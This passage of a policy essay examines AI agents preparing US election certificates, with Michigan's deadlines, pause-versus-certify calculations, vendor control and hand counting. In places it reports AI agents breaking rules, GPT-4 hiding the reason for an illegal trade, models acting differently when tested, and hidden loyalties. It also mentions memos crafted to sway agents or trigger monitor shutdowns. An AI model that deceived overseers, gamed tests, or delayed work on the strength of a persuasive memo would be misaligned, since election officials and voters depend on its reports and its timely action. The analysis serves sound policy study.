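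In 96% of the 6,743 violations, the agent mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning, so a supervisor who read the answers would have seen most of them. Many agents that had broken the rule also corrected themselves when the user asked them to double-check. Okamoto and colleagues describe an earlier, less reassuring experiment from 2024, in which GPT-4 made an illegal insider trade under pressure from its manager and then hid the reason.

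### Objections to law-following AI

Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that the proposal has to choose between the letter of the law and its spirit. An agent that follows the letter may satisfy the wording while defeating the purpose. An agent that follows the spirit has to work out the law's purpose, which brings back the disputes about values that the proposal was supposed to avoid. O'Keefe and colleagues can answer that law at least comes from a small set of recognised sources and has courts to settle disagreements, while morality has no such courts. This is a good answer when there is time to ask a court. For certification, the letter and the purpose mostly agree, because a fixed date exists to stop officials from deciding for themselves when they are satisfied.

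Her second objection is that nobody has shown law to be technically easier to instil than values. She cites experiments in which agents overrode explicit prohibitions, notes that some models behave well when they detect a test, and warns of "performative compliance". O'Keefe and colleagues concede much of this, writing that current training methods frequently fail and that agents will not follow the law by default. They argue for law over values mainly on grounds of legitimacy, since legislatures enact laws and AI companies choose values. Neither point shows that a particular agent is trustworthy. Hernandez Delgado proposes legal benchmarks and monitoring after deployment.

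An election office could also put the fixed rules in ordinary software outside the model. A program that holds the credentials for the state's reporting system could be set to transmit a list of electors only with the governor's certificate, even if some argument had persuaded the agent to send it without one. This would protect against forbidden actions, but it could not ensure that the agent's figures are right.

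A shared interpretation could also concentrate power. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine one district judge's ruling changing the behaviour of every law-following agent in the country, and suggest sending such disputes to a randomly drawn panel of judges. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt 2026) warns that legal doctrine could become more centralised and brittle. In 2020 Trump's allies had to persuade officials one by one, and many refused for different reasons. If one company's model handled certificates in 500 counties, an argument that worked in one county might work in all of them. Fixed rules taken from each state's code would reduce this risk, although a flaw in shared software would still affect every county that used it.

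The simplest alternative is to keep AI agents out of this work. O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical of a general ban, because agents could improve public services and because foreign governments that adopt them might gain an advantage. Those reasons are weaker for a county certificate, because it is a short document that officials prepare a few times a year, and foreign governments gain no advantage if a clerk sends it herself.

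## What should an agent do when legal review would miss a deadline?

When an AI agent handling certification stops to ask a person, the delay can decide the dispute. Designers often make agents do this when they are unsure, because in most tasks a pause does little harm. Suppose the imagined county's agent sends every disputed instruction to the county attorney and waits for an answer. The director's memo arrives three days before the deadline, and the attorney needs four days to study it. Even if he concludes that the memo is worthless, the county will have missed its deadline and the director will have the delay she asked for. By waiting, the agent is in effect refusing to certify, as Cochise County's supervisors did in 2022.

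An office can get legal advice without stopping work. During the 2024 elections, advice from the attorney for Iron County, Utah, helped avert a dispute over certification, according to Protect Democracy. The agent could likewise send the memo to the attorney and keep preparing the certificate. The decision is harder if the deadline arrives before the attorney answers. The harm from waiting then depends on how much time the later steps have to spare.

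### Michigan's calendar for 2028

The next presidential election is on 7 November 2028. *Michigan Election Law* (1954, since amended many times) sets most of its deadlines by counting forward from election day or back from the day the electors meet. Under federal law, the electors meet on the first Tuesday after the second Wednesday in December, and the ECRA requires the governor's certificate at least six days before they meet.

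| Date | Step | Time until the next step | If officials miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2028 | Election | 14 days | |
| 21 November | Last day for counties to certify | 6 days | The state board takes over the county's canvass |
| 27 November | Last day for the state board to certify | 16 days | A court can order the board to act |
| 13 December | Governor's certificate due; recounts normally end by 3 p.m. | 6 days | A court can order a certificate until 18 December |
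| 19 December | Electors vote | 18 days | No later date, because all electors must vote on the same day |
| 6 January 2029 | Congress counts the votes | | |

The state board could probably finish one county's canvass in the six days after 21 November, which include Thanksgiving and a weekend. But if many counties used the same agent and all received the same memo, the board might have to canvass dozens of Michigan's 83 counties at once. Even in 2026, when every county certified, the state board voted on 23 November, its last permitted day, according to the Michigan Secretary of State's *Michigan Board of State Canvassers certifies record-breaking 2026 General Election* (2026).

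A recount would need most of the 16 days after state certification. Candidates have two days to ask for one, so if the board certifies on 27 November, a recount of the paper ballots can take up to 14 days. If the board waited another week for someone to inspect the machines, the recount would have seven days.

Deadlines are tighter in a close race. If the unofficial presidential margin is under 25,000 votes, the secretary of state must speed up the canvass and may tell counties to finish by Friday 17 November. The state board then has until Monday 20 November. An older version of the law, reproduced by GreenInfo (2024), gave the state board until the 20th day even on the expedited schedule. Such a margin is quite possible, since Donald Trump won Michigan by fewer than 11,000 votes in 2016. A close race is also when somebody is most likely to send a county a memo.

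When officials have refused to certify elections, courts have quickly ordered them to do so. In 2022, two days after Otero County's commissioners refused, the New Mexico Supreme Court ordered them to certify. An Arizona judge did the same three days after Cochise County's supervisors refused. Three days is half the usual gap between county and state certification in Michigan, and the entire gap on the expedited schedule.

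The Otero and Cochise cases moved quickly because the law was settled. A new legal question can take much longer. In 2026 Michelle McQueer, a township clerk in Michigan, challenged a state rule on voter records and got a final judgment after 82 days, according to a supporter's post quoted in PJ Media's *Michigan GOP Wins* (2026). The electors meet 42 days after the 2028 election, so a county that waits for a court to settle a new legal theory may still be waiting when they vote.

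### When would a pause be worth its cost?

A simple rule weighs the two possible mistakes against each other. Pause only if:

p × Cw × (1 − r) > (1 − p) × Cd

Here p is the chance that the concern is real and decisive, so that the county would certify the wrong winner unless someone acted on it. Cw is the harm from certifying the wrong winner, r is the chance that a recount or a court would later correct the result, and Cd is the harm from missing the deadline. The left side is the expected harm from certifying a wrong result, and the right side is the expected harm from delaying a correct one.

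These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the harms. Only their ratio matters, so let a wrong certification count as 100 and a missed deadline as 10. The director's memo identifies no missing or miscounted votes, so p, the probability that the certification would be wrong, might be 1%. If recounts and courts would correct nine errors in ten, the left side, the expected harm of certifying, is 0.01 × 100 × 0.1, or 0.1. The right side, the expected harm of pausing, is 0.99 × 10, or 9.9. That is 99 times as large, so the agent should not pause.

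The table varies p and r while keeping both costs the same.

| Chance the concern is real and decisive (p) | r = 0.9 | r = 0.5 | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Certify | Certify | Certify |
| 10% | Certify | Certify | Pause |
| 30% | Certify | Pause | Pause |
| 60% | Pause | Pause | Pause |

With r at 0.9, waiting becomes the better choice when p passes 50%. The threshold falls to about 17% with r at 0.5, and to about 9% if nobody could ever correct the result. Even then, a vague doubt about machines would not justify missing the deadline, but a specific discrepancy might. In Lucas County, Ohio, anyone who had noticed the uncounted ballots before certification might have put p at 50%. Ohio lets its boards amend certified results, so r might be 0.95. The two sides are then 2.5 and 5, and the board should certify and correct the result later. If r were only 0.5, the left side would be 25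 and the board should wait.

In Michigan, r depends partly on the margin and on the losing candidate's money. The state automatically recounts a statewide race only when the margin is 0.1% or less, which is 5,000 votes if five million people vote. Otherwise a candidate must request a recount and may have to deposit up to $500 for each precinct, before an inflation adjustment due in 2027. Some ballots may also be impossible to recount. After the 2017 race for Detroit city clerk, a candidate requested a recount of 160 precincts, but officials could not recount 33 of them, which held 7,000 votes, according to the Michigan Legislature's *Recount Procedures; Amend S.B. 603 & 604* (2025). The legislature has since changed the recount law, so r is probably higher now.

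The cost of a missed deadline, Cd, also depends on the step. If one Michigan county misses the 21 November deadline, the state board can finish the work, so Cd might be only 1. With r at 0.9, a 9% chance of a decisive error would then justify a pause. If the governor misses the 13 December deadline, the state's electoral votes may be in doubt. Setting Cd at 100 for that step raises the threshold to 91%.

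The rule leans towards pausing because it assumes that a pause would always find the error and that missing a deadline does no harm when the concern is real. So if the rule is against a pause, a fuller calculation normally would be too.

But a result in favour of pausing does not make the pause lawful, because Michigan's canvassers must certify even if they doubt the returns. The rule is therefore more useful to people choosing an agent's settings before an election than to an agent deciding on the day. The memo's author would be trying to raise the agent's estimate of p, and could try again with a more persuasive memo. An agent that finds a large discrepancy should tell the whole board, which can correct the returns before the deadline or ask a court for more time.

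### Acts that nobody can undo

McQueer's lawsuit concerned electronic pollbooks, the computer files that poll workers use to check in voters. A state rule required clerks to delete the files by the seventh day after the final canvass and certification, but state law required them to keep election records for 22 months. The Michigan Court of Claims, which had already issued a temporary order to preserve the files, held the rule invalid on 2 November 2026, the day before the midterms. Kevin Kijewski, a Republican candidate for attorney general who backed the suit, wrote in a post quoted by the conservative site PJ Media that the judge put the cost of keeping the files at no more than $100 per additional flash drive. The state could still appeal.

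An agent told to delete those files should have paused. Deleted records may be gone for good, so r is close to zero, and waiting does almost no harm, so Cd is small. With Cd at 0.1 and r at 0, a 1% doubt makes the left side 1 and the right side about 0.1. That doubt is enough to justify delaying the deletion, though it was far too weak to justify delaying a certificate. The state presumably had a reason for wanting voters' data off its laptops, but clerks could have removed the data by moving the files to encrypted drives.

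The rules for releasing equipment are similar. Michigan law lets the secretary of state release ballots and voting machines only after 30 days from state certification, which in 2028 means after 27 December if the board takes all the time it has to certify. She may not release those from precincts where a candidate has asked for a recount or a court has forbidden release. No provision requires her to release anything by a particular date, so an agent that waits for a written answer breaks no duty unless a judge has issued a warrant or order.

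Some acts look like preservation but become irreversible at the deadline. Around election day in 2026, the Trump administration wanted states to set aside ballots that it suspected noncitizens had cast. UA.News' *The Trump Administration May Require States to Set Aside Suspicious Ballots* (2026), which relied on Fox News, reports that the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit let the administration resume asking but did not require states to comply. Officials can keep a ballot safe in a sealed box and count it later, but if nobody decides about it before the canvass closes, an eligible voter may lose her vote. An agent asked to set ballots aside would need both a reason for removing them from the count and a date for returning them.

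### Who decides when time runs out

Some officials want to cause delay. *How rogue counties could help Trump and throw the midterms into chaos* (Rivas, 2026) reports that since 2020, fringe local officials have increasingly used certification to hold up results and force states to intervene. Such officials would look for ways to make an agent wait, and each of the following designs gives them one to try.

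An office could set a default action in advance. For example, the agent could send the signed certificate at noon on the last day unless a court order in force forbids it. If the board has not signed by the end of that day, the agent could send the county's records to the state board, as Michigan law requires. An official who wanted a delay would then have to keep the certificate from being ready, perhaps by holding back one precinct's returns if the agent would not send an incomplete file. The default therefore has to cover missing papers too, by having the agent alert the board and the state while there is time to find them.

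The Michigan Legislature has already decided what the governor must do if a recount or court ruling is late. If an automatic statewide recount is unfinished at 3 p.m. on 13 December 2028, the governor must certify the original result. An emergency or a court order can extend a presidential recount until 11:59 p.m. on 17 December. If that recount changes the winner and the state Supreme Court has not ruled by 4 p.m. the next day, the governor must issue a new certificate before midnight. In both cases, the governor uses the latest count that officials have finished and certified.

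These defaults can reward delay by the candidate who is ahead. The Michigan Legislature's rules give an opponent 48 hours to object to a recount petition and the state board four more days to rule. If a candidate petitions on 29 November, the ruling might not come until 5 December, and a recount that waited for it would have eight days left. Candidates can also challenge individual ballots, and the county board must hear each challenge before it finishes. A leading candidate could challenge hundreds, knowing that the original result stands if time runs out.

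The later default also has a legal weakness. The ECRA provides only for replacements that a court has ordered, according to the amended text in OpenJurist's *Determination of controversy as to appointment of electors* (1948), and no court would have ordered Michigan's automatic replacement. Congress might therefore not accept it. A candidate who won a late recount would be safer asking the court to order the new certificate than relying on the automatic replacement.

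The agent could pass the question to a named person who must answer by a set hour, instead of acting on its own. For a county deadline of 21 November, that could be 5 p.m. on Friday 17 November, which leaves four days to get a court order. On the expedited schedule it would have to be several days earlier. If the named person doesn't answer, the office can go ahead with the default. The office should name someone other than the person who gave the disputed instruction, because otherwise the director who wants the delay might be the one deciding. It could also require two officials from different parties to agree before the agent holds anything back, so that neither could cause a delay alone.

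Finally, the agent could refer the dispute to the county attorney and the state, who can go to court while it keeps working. Michigan handles presidential disputes similarly. A losing candidate can go straight to the state Supreme Court within 48 hours of the state board's certification, if an error cost that candidate the state. The case must not delay the board, the governor or a recount, and no party may ask for preliminary relief. Without such limits, somebody could file a weak suit and tell the county to wait because a case was pending. A temporary order would block certification more effectively, because it only has to be in force when the deadline passes. UA.News reported that the Ninth Circuit issued three orders in about 12 hours in the dispute over suspected noncitizens' ballots. An agent should therefore check the docket again just before it acts, and keep the certificate ready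 in case a judge lifts an order that evening.

Someone could also get around all these designs by getting the agent shut down. Many AI systems have monitors that stop an agent when it behaves strangely, and text hidden in a memo could provoke that behaviour on the morning of the deadline. The office should be able to block deletions and releases without blocking the certificate, and a clerk should have a copy of the certificate that she can send herself.

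## Would automation protect elections from intimidation and staff turnover?

A clerk who can send the certificate herself is vulnerable to threats and may leave the job before the next election. An AI agent would not leave, and nobody could frighten it. But somebody would control its instructions, and anyone who wanted to stop a county from certifying could pressure that person instead.

### Threats against election workers

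In early 2026, 32% of local officials said they had experienced threats, harassment or abuse because of their job, according to the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey* (2026). 14% reported a threat, which the Center defined as an explicit or implied intention to harm somebody. Nearly two-thirds of that group, or about 9% of all officials, had received threats in person, most often at the office.

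A year earlier, 38% had reported threats, harassment or abuse. The drop is probably too large to be due to chance, but it is weak evidence that the job has become safer. The Brennan Center surveys people who still hold the job, so an official who resigns after a threat is no longer counted, and her successor may not have received one yet. The Center also reported that half of officials feared political leaders would interfere with their work, and 45% were concerned about politically motivated investigations.

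Ruby Freeman and her daughter Shaye Moss counted ballots in Fulton County, Georgia, in 2020. Rudy Giuliani falsely accused them of ballot tampering, and Trump supporters harassed and threatened them. Moss said the lies had changed "every aspect of our lives", according to Democracy Now!'s *Rudy Giuliani ordered to pay $148 million to Georgia election workers* (2023). The two women sued in December 2021. A judge found Giuliani liable without a trial in August 2023, and that December a jury awarded them $148.1 million, according to their law firm, Willkie (2025).

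Sisak (2025) reported that in January 2025 Giuliani agreed to pay them an undisclosed amount and never speak ill of them again, in exchange for keeping his homes and belongings. Their lawyers told the court the next month that he had satisfied the judgment, according to SAN's *Giuliani satisfies $148 million judgment over 2020 election defamation case*. The law did compensate them, but more than four years after the election, too late to help a worker deciding whether to come in the next morning.

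The Justice Department subpoenaed the contact details of nearly 3,000 people who worked on Fulton's 2020 election, including volunteers. Judge William Ray, a Trump appointee, quashed the subpoena on 7 July 2026 (Homan, *DOJ can't subpoena Fulton County election workers' information, Trump-appointed judge rules*, 2026). He agreed with the county's election board that any offences were too old to prosecute. He also saw no evidence that the grand jury, rather than the prosecutors, wanted the information (Sneed, Polantz and colleagues, *Judge quashes Justice Department subpoena for information about 2020 election workers*, 2026). The department said the ruling jeopardised a "long-delayed assessment of 2020 election processes" (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Fulton ruling hands Trump administration another loss amid election push*, 2026). It had appealed by August (Atlanta Journal-Constitution,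 *What Georgia Republicans' Tillman Rally revealed ahead of November*, 2026).

In the week of Ray's ruling, CNN obtained a letter in which the department warned several states that officials who knowingly kept noncitizens on the voter rolls, or helped them receive ballots, could face criminal liability.

### How many officials leave

The best figures on departures come from the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Election Official Turnover Rates from 2000-2024*. The Center, a Washington think tank, worked with Joshua Ferrer and Daniel Thompson of the University of California, Los Angeles, to compile records of 18,644 chief local election officials in 6,290 jurisdictions across all 50 states. The share of offices that changed hands over a four-year cycle rose from 28% in 2004 to 39% in 2022, according to Michigan Public (2024). The Center later put the 2024 rate at 41%, the highest in at least 25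 years, according to OPB's *Voting officials are leaving their jobs at the highest rate in decades* (2025).

This measure treats a retirement, a lost election and a resignation after a death threat the same way, so it cannot show how many people threats drove out. In 2024 the Bipartisan Policy Center's *New Data Provides Insights into Twenty Years of Election Official Turnover* described a steady rise over two decades with "only a slight uptick after the 2020 election". A year later the same researchers had stronger evidence that 2020 had made a difference. WYSU (2025) reported that about two in five of the officials who ran that election had left before the 2024 cycle, and that the trend was especially pronounced in large jurisdictions, which Trump's campaign had often targeted with false claims. Threats probably account for some of these departures, but pay has long been low and changing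 laws keep adding to the work.

Half of the chief local election officials in Western states have left since November 2020, often partway through a term, according to Issue One's *Turning the tide on turnover*.

Offices lose less knowledge to turnover than these rates suggest. New chief officials have spent an average of eight years in an election office, typically as a deputy, Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center told Public News Service (2024). About two-thirds of all chief officials had already run a presidential election. But the 2025 update found that officials' experience was declining, according to News From The States.

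### Who left the federal government

The federal staff who helped protect the 2020 result could tell local officials which claims were false. ProPublica has detailed how much their offices have shrunk. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, fired or transferred all of its roughly three dozen election specialists. The Justice Department's Public Integrity Section, which reviewed politically sensitive cases, shrank from 36 people to two. Nearly all of the roughly 30 career lawyers in the department's voting section resigned or moved.

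In their place, Trump has installed about two dozen people in positions that could affect elections. Ten of them worked to reverse the 2020 result. At least 11 administration appointees have ties to the Election Integrity Network, an activist group led by Cleta Mitchell, the lawyer who joined Trump's call to Brad Raffensperger. ProPublica's reporting relied on about 30 current and former officials, most of them anonymous. The Department of Homeland Security said that CISA had strayed into "electioneering" and that the department hires vetted experts with diverse backgrounds.

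Paul Brown's case shows how an official's refusal can fail. Brown ran the FBI's Atlanta office when Kurt Olsen, Trump's director of election security, asked him to seize Fulton County's ballots and gave him a report to justify it. Brown's team found that Georgia's election board had already examined the report's allegations, dismissed many and put others down to human error. The team wrote an affidavit that was too weak to support a seizure. Soon afterwards Brown had to choose between retiring and moving to another office, according to people who knew of the exchange. The FBI says he "elected to retire". His replacement went ahead with the seizure.

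### The case for automation

If everyone knows that the county's agent will send the signed certificate at noon on the last day, nobody gains much by threatening the clerk who would otherwise send it. For this to work, the clerk must be able to send the certificate early but not to stop the agent from sending it. This arrangement would protect only some of the people at risk. Freeman and Moss were handling ballots, which an agent that prepares certificates would not do. Election offices would also still have staff, and most in-person threats occur there.

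An agent could also keep a record of every deadline and every required check, so that this knowledge isn't lost when a clerk leaves. Most new chiefs have worked in an election office for years, so this would help most in small offices with no deputy to promote. Someone would still have to update the agent whenever the law changed. Staff who relied on it might also forget how to do the work themselves, which would leave the office less prepared than before if the agent failed on the day of a deadline.

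Logging may be the strongest of these arguments. The recording of Trump's call to Raffensperger is better evidence than other officials' memories of their calls. An agent could likewise record who told it to withhold a certificate, and when. But the log would also list the staff who gave the agent instructions, which is the kind of information the Justice Department wanted from Fulton County. An office could identify staff in the log by role and keep their names in a separate sealed file.

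Some pressure on officials is legitimate. Wayne County's board gave way to a public outcry in 2020, and others have given way to court orders. An agent would ignore public outcry as readily as threats, so its instructions would have to require it to obey court orders.

### Who controls the instructions

*It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025), an essay about the Trump administration's plans to automate federal work, describes civil servants as "ballast". A president's order often has no practical effect until it changes what public servants do, and their number and continuity slow that change. If AI systems did the work, a leader could redirect an agency by changing a prompt. In Brown's case, somebody had to remove a senior official and find a successor, and people who knew about it later talked to reporters. If an agent had judged Olsen's report, rewording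 its instructions might have been enough, and perhaps nobody outside the office would have noticed.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought share Anthropic's worry that AI could replace the people who might refuse to help a leader seize power. They also warn that a developer could build a hidden loyalty into a system that passes its safety tests. They are mainly concerned with AI far more capable than a certificate-drafting agent, including military systems. But even a certificate-drafting agent could delay a certificate, because it would only have to do nothing.

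States and counties run elections, so a president cannot change a county's agent with one instruction, as might happen in a federal agency. The closest equivalent to the president in Schneier and Sanders's argument is a vendor that serves many counties, or a state office that picks the software for all of them. Schneier and Sanders consider AI companies secretive, vulnerable to coercion by political leaders and keen to win their favour. They also accept AI for "ministerial tasks" such as processing routine applications, if the public can oversee it. Certification is ministerial in law, so an agent would take away little legitimate discretion, but it would also remove the chance for a person to refuse when somebody claims a discretion that the law does not give.

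An agent would not fear prosecution either, which is part of the case for law-following AI. Fear can also mislead officials. One who has read the Justice Department's letter might remove eligible voters to be safe. A vendor's employee who tampered with an agent could still go to prison, but the fear of prosecution would have to restrain one or two people instead of hundreds.

Some Georgia Republicans have a similar worry about central control. Counties count the votes in public, but state officials receive unofficial totals on election night in a facility that some call "the bunker". In July 2026 the State Election Board approved a rule requiring officials to tabulate and combine votes in public, although a judge had ruled that Raffensperger did not have to let people watch. Board member Carolyn Roddy did not accuse Raffensperger's staff of anything, but said, "It's that they could if they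 wanted to," according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Raffensperger says audit bolsters case for touchscreen voting system* (2026). Raffensperger's spokesman replied that the board cannot make rules contrary to Georgia law. Roddy's concern would apply more strongly to a private vendor, because a state office answers to voters.

### How many people it takes in Michigan

Each of Michigan's 83 counties has a four-member board of canvassers, and a tie blocks certification, as it briefly did in Wayne County. Blocking certification in every county today would take two members from each board, or 166 people. If every county instead used the same vendor's agent to prepare its certificate, and the vendor could change the agent's instructions remotely, one employee with the right access could keep all 83 boards from receiving a certificate to sign.

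Comparing 166 with one exaggerates the difference, because two members of the state board could delay the state's result by deadlocking the last step. The larger difference is in who could correct the problem.

| What holds up certification | People who must cooperate | Who could still finish the job |
|---|---|---|
| One county board, today | 2 | The state board, which takes over the canvass |
| All 83 county boards, today | 166 | The state board, with 83 canvasses to complete |
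| The state board, today | 2 | A court, which can order the board to certify |
| One vendor's agent in every county, where staff can still do the work by hand | 1 | Staff in each county |
| One vendor's agent in every county and at the state board, with no manual procedure | 1 | The vendor, if somebody can make it reverse the change |

In the last case, a court could order the canvassers to certify, but they would have no totals to approve until the vendor restored the agent or staff worked out how to replace it. Courts have a quick, familiar procedure for dealing with a reluctant board, but much less practice with a software company that says it is investigating a fault.

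### What the remedies cost

A county could require officials from two parties to approve every change to the agent's instructions or software. Nobody could then alter the agent alone, though a vendor that hosted it could still switch it off. Either party could also block a needed repair. The office could keep using the last approved version until both parties agreed, but if that version had the fault, staff would have to go back to working by hand.

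Publishing the instructions would let anyone check whether they matched the election code and whether somebody had changed them. It would also help someone write a memo that the agent would accept, because they could test drafts on a copy. Publication would reveal only part of what controls the agent, since the company that makes the underlying model can change the agent's behaviour without changing the instructions. The county would need to lock the model version before the election and test it again after any update.

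Buying from several vendors would limit how far one company's decision could spread, and Davidson and his co-authors recommend this for critical government systems. Small counties would lose the savings from a shared contract, and the state would have to check several products. Paper procedures and annual practice would protect against such a decision by any vendor, but they need staff time. Eighty percent of the officials in the Brennan Center's survey already say their budgets must grow over the next five years.

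Human signatures keep the decision with officials whom voters can identify and courts can order to act. A signature means little if the signers cannot check the figures, so they would need the ballot and vote counts from a source other than the agent. Signing also exposes them to the threats that automation was supposed to remove. Michigan law gives them some protection that software does not, because a canvasser who is threatened can truthfully answer that she has no choice, and that if her board refuses, the state board will certify the county's votes without it.

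## How does distrust of voting machines limit the use of AI?

Some Americans do not trust the machines that count votes, so signatures on a certificate of the results do not reassure them. Since 2020, activists and some local officials have campaigned to replace tabulators with hand counts. Counties that tried hand counting found it slow, and the counts gave no sign that the machines had picked the wrong winners. But some of the campaigners' arguments are reasonable, and they apply more strongly to AI than to scanners.

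### The case against the machines

A private company normally owns a tabulator's code, which voters cannot see, and the county depends on that company for updates and repairs. Most Georgia voters also cannot read the part of their ballot that the scanner counts, because it is a QR code. Officials can check the results later, as Votebeat noted in 2025, but this helps only if someone does it.

Security experts have found weaknesses in Georgia's voting system, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia board asks Trump administration to investigate voting machines* (2026) reported no indication that anyone had tampered with the machines during an election. Georgia's 2020 hand tally confirmed the winner. Wisconsin recounted its 2016 presidential votes, mostly by hand, and Donald Trump's lead grew by 131 votes out of nearly three million.

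### Four counties

In March 2022 the commissioners of Nye County, Nevada, voted unanimously for hand counting at the request of Jim Marchant, a Republican candidate for secretary of state. According to PBS, they had no evidence of tampering. The county clerk resigned, and her successor, Mark Kampf, ran a hand count alongside the machines, which still supplied the official result.

On the first day of the hand count, about 60 volunteers counted some 900 ballots (Stern, *Nevada officials begin unprecedented hand count of ballots*). One team found within half an hour that its tallies for eight candidates did not match. After a recount that took nearly 40 minutes, the tallies for two candidates still did not match (Associated Press, 2022). Court orders then interrupted the work for two weeks, and the volunteers had not finished when the commissioners canvassed the results (*Pahrump Valley Times*).

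Kampf said the hand count agreed with the machines 99.89% of the time and that the machines caused the differences by missing faint marks that people could see. He may be right about some ballots, since a scanner ignores marks below a set darkness. But he was judging his own project, and someone else would have to examine the disputed ballots to settle the point. His figure is good evidence against the suspicion that started the project, because machines that switched votes on a large scale would not have matched a hand count so closely.

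In January 2023, supervisors in Shasta County, California, voted three to two to end the county's contract with Dominion Voting Systems. The majority argued that "you can't put a price tag on voter trust," according to Shasta County's *Board of Supervisors Vote to Terminate Contract with Dominion Voting Systems*. The county clerk estimated that counting one election by hand would cost about $1.6 million and require at least 1,200 temporary workers, according to Election Law Blog. The county also had to spend $800,000 on new machines to comply with voting rights laws. Federal law entitles disabled voters to vote independently, which in practice requires some equipment.

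California's legislature responded with a law that bans hand counting in regular elections with more than 1,000 registered voters and in special elections with more than 5,000. It also stops officials from ending a voting machine contract before they have a replacement, according to The Signal's *Bill signed to limit hand vote counts in elections* (2024). The vast majority of places that rely mainly on hand counting already have fewer than 1,000 voters, according to The Nevada Independent. Shasta went back to scanners and its usual hand check of a random 1% of ballots. The law ensures that a county always has a way to count, but it probably did little to persuade the supervisors' supporters that the scanners can be trusted.

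Officials in Mohave County, Arizona, tested hand counting before deciding whether to adopt it. In June 2023, seven experienced staff spent three eight-hour days counting 850 ballots and made 46 errors, according to NACo, the national association of counties. The ballots averaged 36 races each, according to The Star News Network (2023), a conservative outlet. The test therefore took about 12 minutes of staff time per ballot and, if each error affected one race, produced mistakes in about 0.15% of the races counted. The elections director estimated that a full count would need more than 245 new workers. The supervisors rejected the plan in August and again in November, after the state's attorney general warned that it would break the law.

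In Texas, each county's party chooses how to count its own primary votes on election day. Republicans in Gillespie County counted theirs by hand in 2024 and had to correct the results from 12 of 13 precincts. Votebeat's *Texas county's GOP officials declared hand count a success* (2024) attributed many of the mistakes to poor penmanship, transposed numbers and simple arithmetic. The party's costs rose from roughly $7,000 in 2020 to more than $40,000. The county paid $160,968 for voting equipment expected to last 15 years, plus $9,120 a year for support and about $6,000 to program each election, according to Votebeat's *Gillespie County's election worker costs more than double* (2024). Spread over 15 years, this comes to about $26,000 in a year with one election.

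| | Ballots counted by hand | Labour | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nye, 2022 | More than 12,000 | More than 200 volunteers | 99.89% agreement with the machines | — |
| Mohave test, 2023 | 850 | Seven staff for three days | 46 errors | About $1.1 million estimated for a full count |
| Gillespie Republicans, 2024 | More than 8,000 | 350 workers, over 2,300 hours | Corrections in 12 of 13 precincts | More than $40,000 |
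| Gillespie Republicans, 2026 | Just under 3,000 | About 60 people signed up beforehand | Officials reported fewer errors than in 2024 | — |

The party tried hand counting again in March 2026. It was short of workers, so machines counted the early votes, but the last precinct still reported at 2:47 a.m. Neill Northington, who said he had first proposed the hand count in 2024, now opposed it because the earlier count had made no meaningful difference to the results. "I don't need the bank to keep a paper ledger for me," he said, according to Votebeat's *Despite fewer ballots than in 2024* (2026). Other Republicans were not persuaded. The county chairman, who considered hand counting unnecessary, was losing his primary by 39% to 61% to a candidate allied with supporters of hand counting, though voters may have had other reasons to replace him.

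### How accurate are people and scanners?

Rice University's *Hand counts of votes may cause errors, says new Rice U. study* (2012) describes an experiment in which participants counted ballots using two common procedures. In teams of four, one person read each vote aloud, another watched the ballot, and two kept tallies. These teams had error rates of 0.5% to 1%. Teams of three sorted the ballots one race at a time without dividing the work, and their error rate reached 2%. The experiment did not include a machine, so it shows that the procedure matters but not whether people do worse than scanners.

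In *Learning from Recounts*, Ansolabehere, Burden and colleagues compared the accuracy of hand counts and scanners using two statewide recounts in Wisconsin, where some places count by hand and others use scanners. They treated the recount as correct and added up every change to a candidate's total in each reporting unit, usually a ward, so that a vote gained in one place did not cancel a vote lost in another. In 2011, when officials recounted every ballot by hand, the original count's error rate was 0.276% for hand-counted ballots and 0.152% for scanned ones. In 2016, the figures were 0.243% and 0.122% in counties that did the whole recount by hand. An earlier study of New Hampshire also found about twice as much error in hand counts, 1.98% against 0.95%.

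Hand counting was more accurate in one comparison, however. In the Wisconsin counties that used scanners for some or all of the 2016 recount, hand-counted ballots had the lower error rate, 0.060% against 0.142%. This is weak evidence because only 41 reporting units there had counted by hand. But none of the recount data come from an experiment. Towns chose their own methods and may differ in other ways.

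Ansolabehere and colleagues attribute most of the errors to administrative mistakes, such as copying a number wrongly, rather than to how people or scanners read the ballots. Hand counting creates more paperwork in which these mistakes can happen. In Gillespie County, staff had to type in and add up tally sheets from 13 precincts for more than 40 races. The mistakes can still happen with scanners, as the missing votes in Lucas County, Ohio, showed. Similarly, a data entry error in Wisconsin in 2011 left an entire city out of the first tally.

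### Barcodes and bans

On 25 March 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the U.S. Election Assistance Commission to rewrite its voting-system guidelines to exclude machines that count votes from barcodes or QR codes. The guidelines are voluntary under federal law, but some states require their equipment to meet them, according to Ballotpedia's *Election Assistance Commission*. The Brennan Center argued in a court brief that the order would leave many states without legally compliant voting systems.

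In January 2026 Judge John Chun barred the Commission from making the change, in a suit by Oregon and Washington, Votebeat reported. He said he was restoring the balance of power between the president, Congress and the states. The ruling concerned who may set the standards, so a state can still decide against barcodes. Some people in the White House wanted to go further. J. Brian Sikma, a presidential assistant, had been involved in efforts to ban voting machines, according to ProPublica's *The untold origins of Trump's plan to sharply restrict mail-in voting* (2026).

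In 2024, Georgia's legislature voted to stop counting votes from QR codes by 1 July 2026. But the state had no replacement ready, and in June 2026 legislators moved the deadline to January 2028 (Dukes, 2026, *Georgia election bill deadlines*). A committee must recommend a system of hand-marked ballots by 31 January 2027. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia is shopping for a new voting system for 2028* (2026), the state paid $107 million for its current equipment in 2019, and buying a new system would take four to six months once legislators had agreed on one.

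In October 2026, less than two weeks before early voting, James Mills, the executive director of Georgia's State Election Board, asked the Justice Department to examine the state's voting machines and give Georgia six months to stop using QR codes. The board's only Democrat called this a "bad-faith attempt" to prepare a challenge to results that Republicans disliked. The legislature shared Mills's policy goal, but his request came too late to produce a new system for the midterms, and it gave any losing candidate an official letter to cite.

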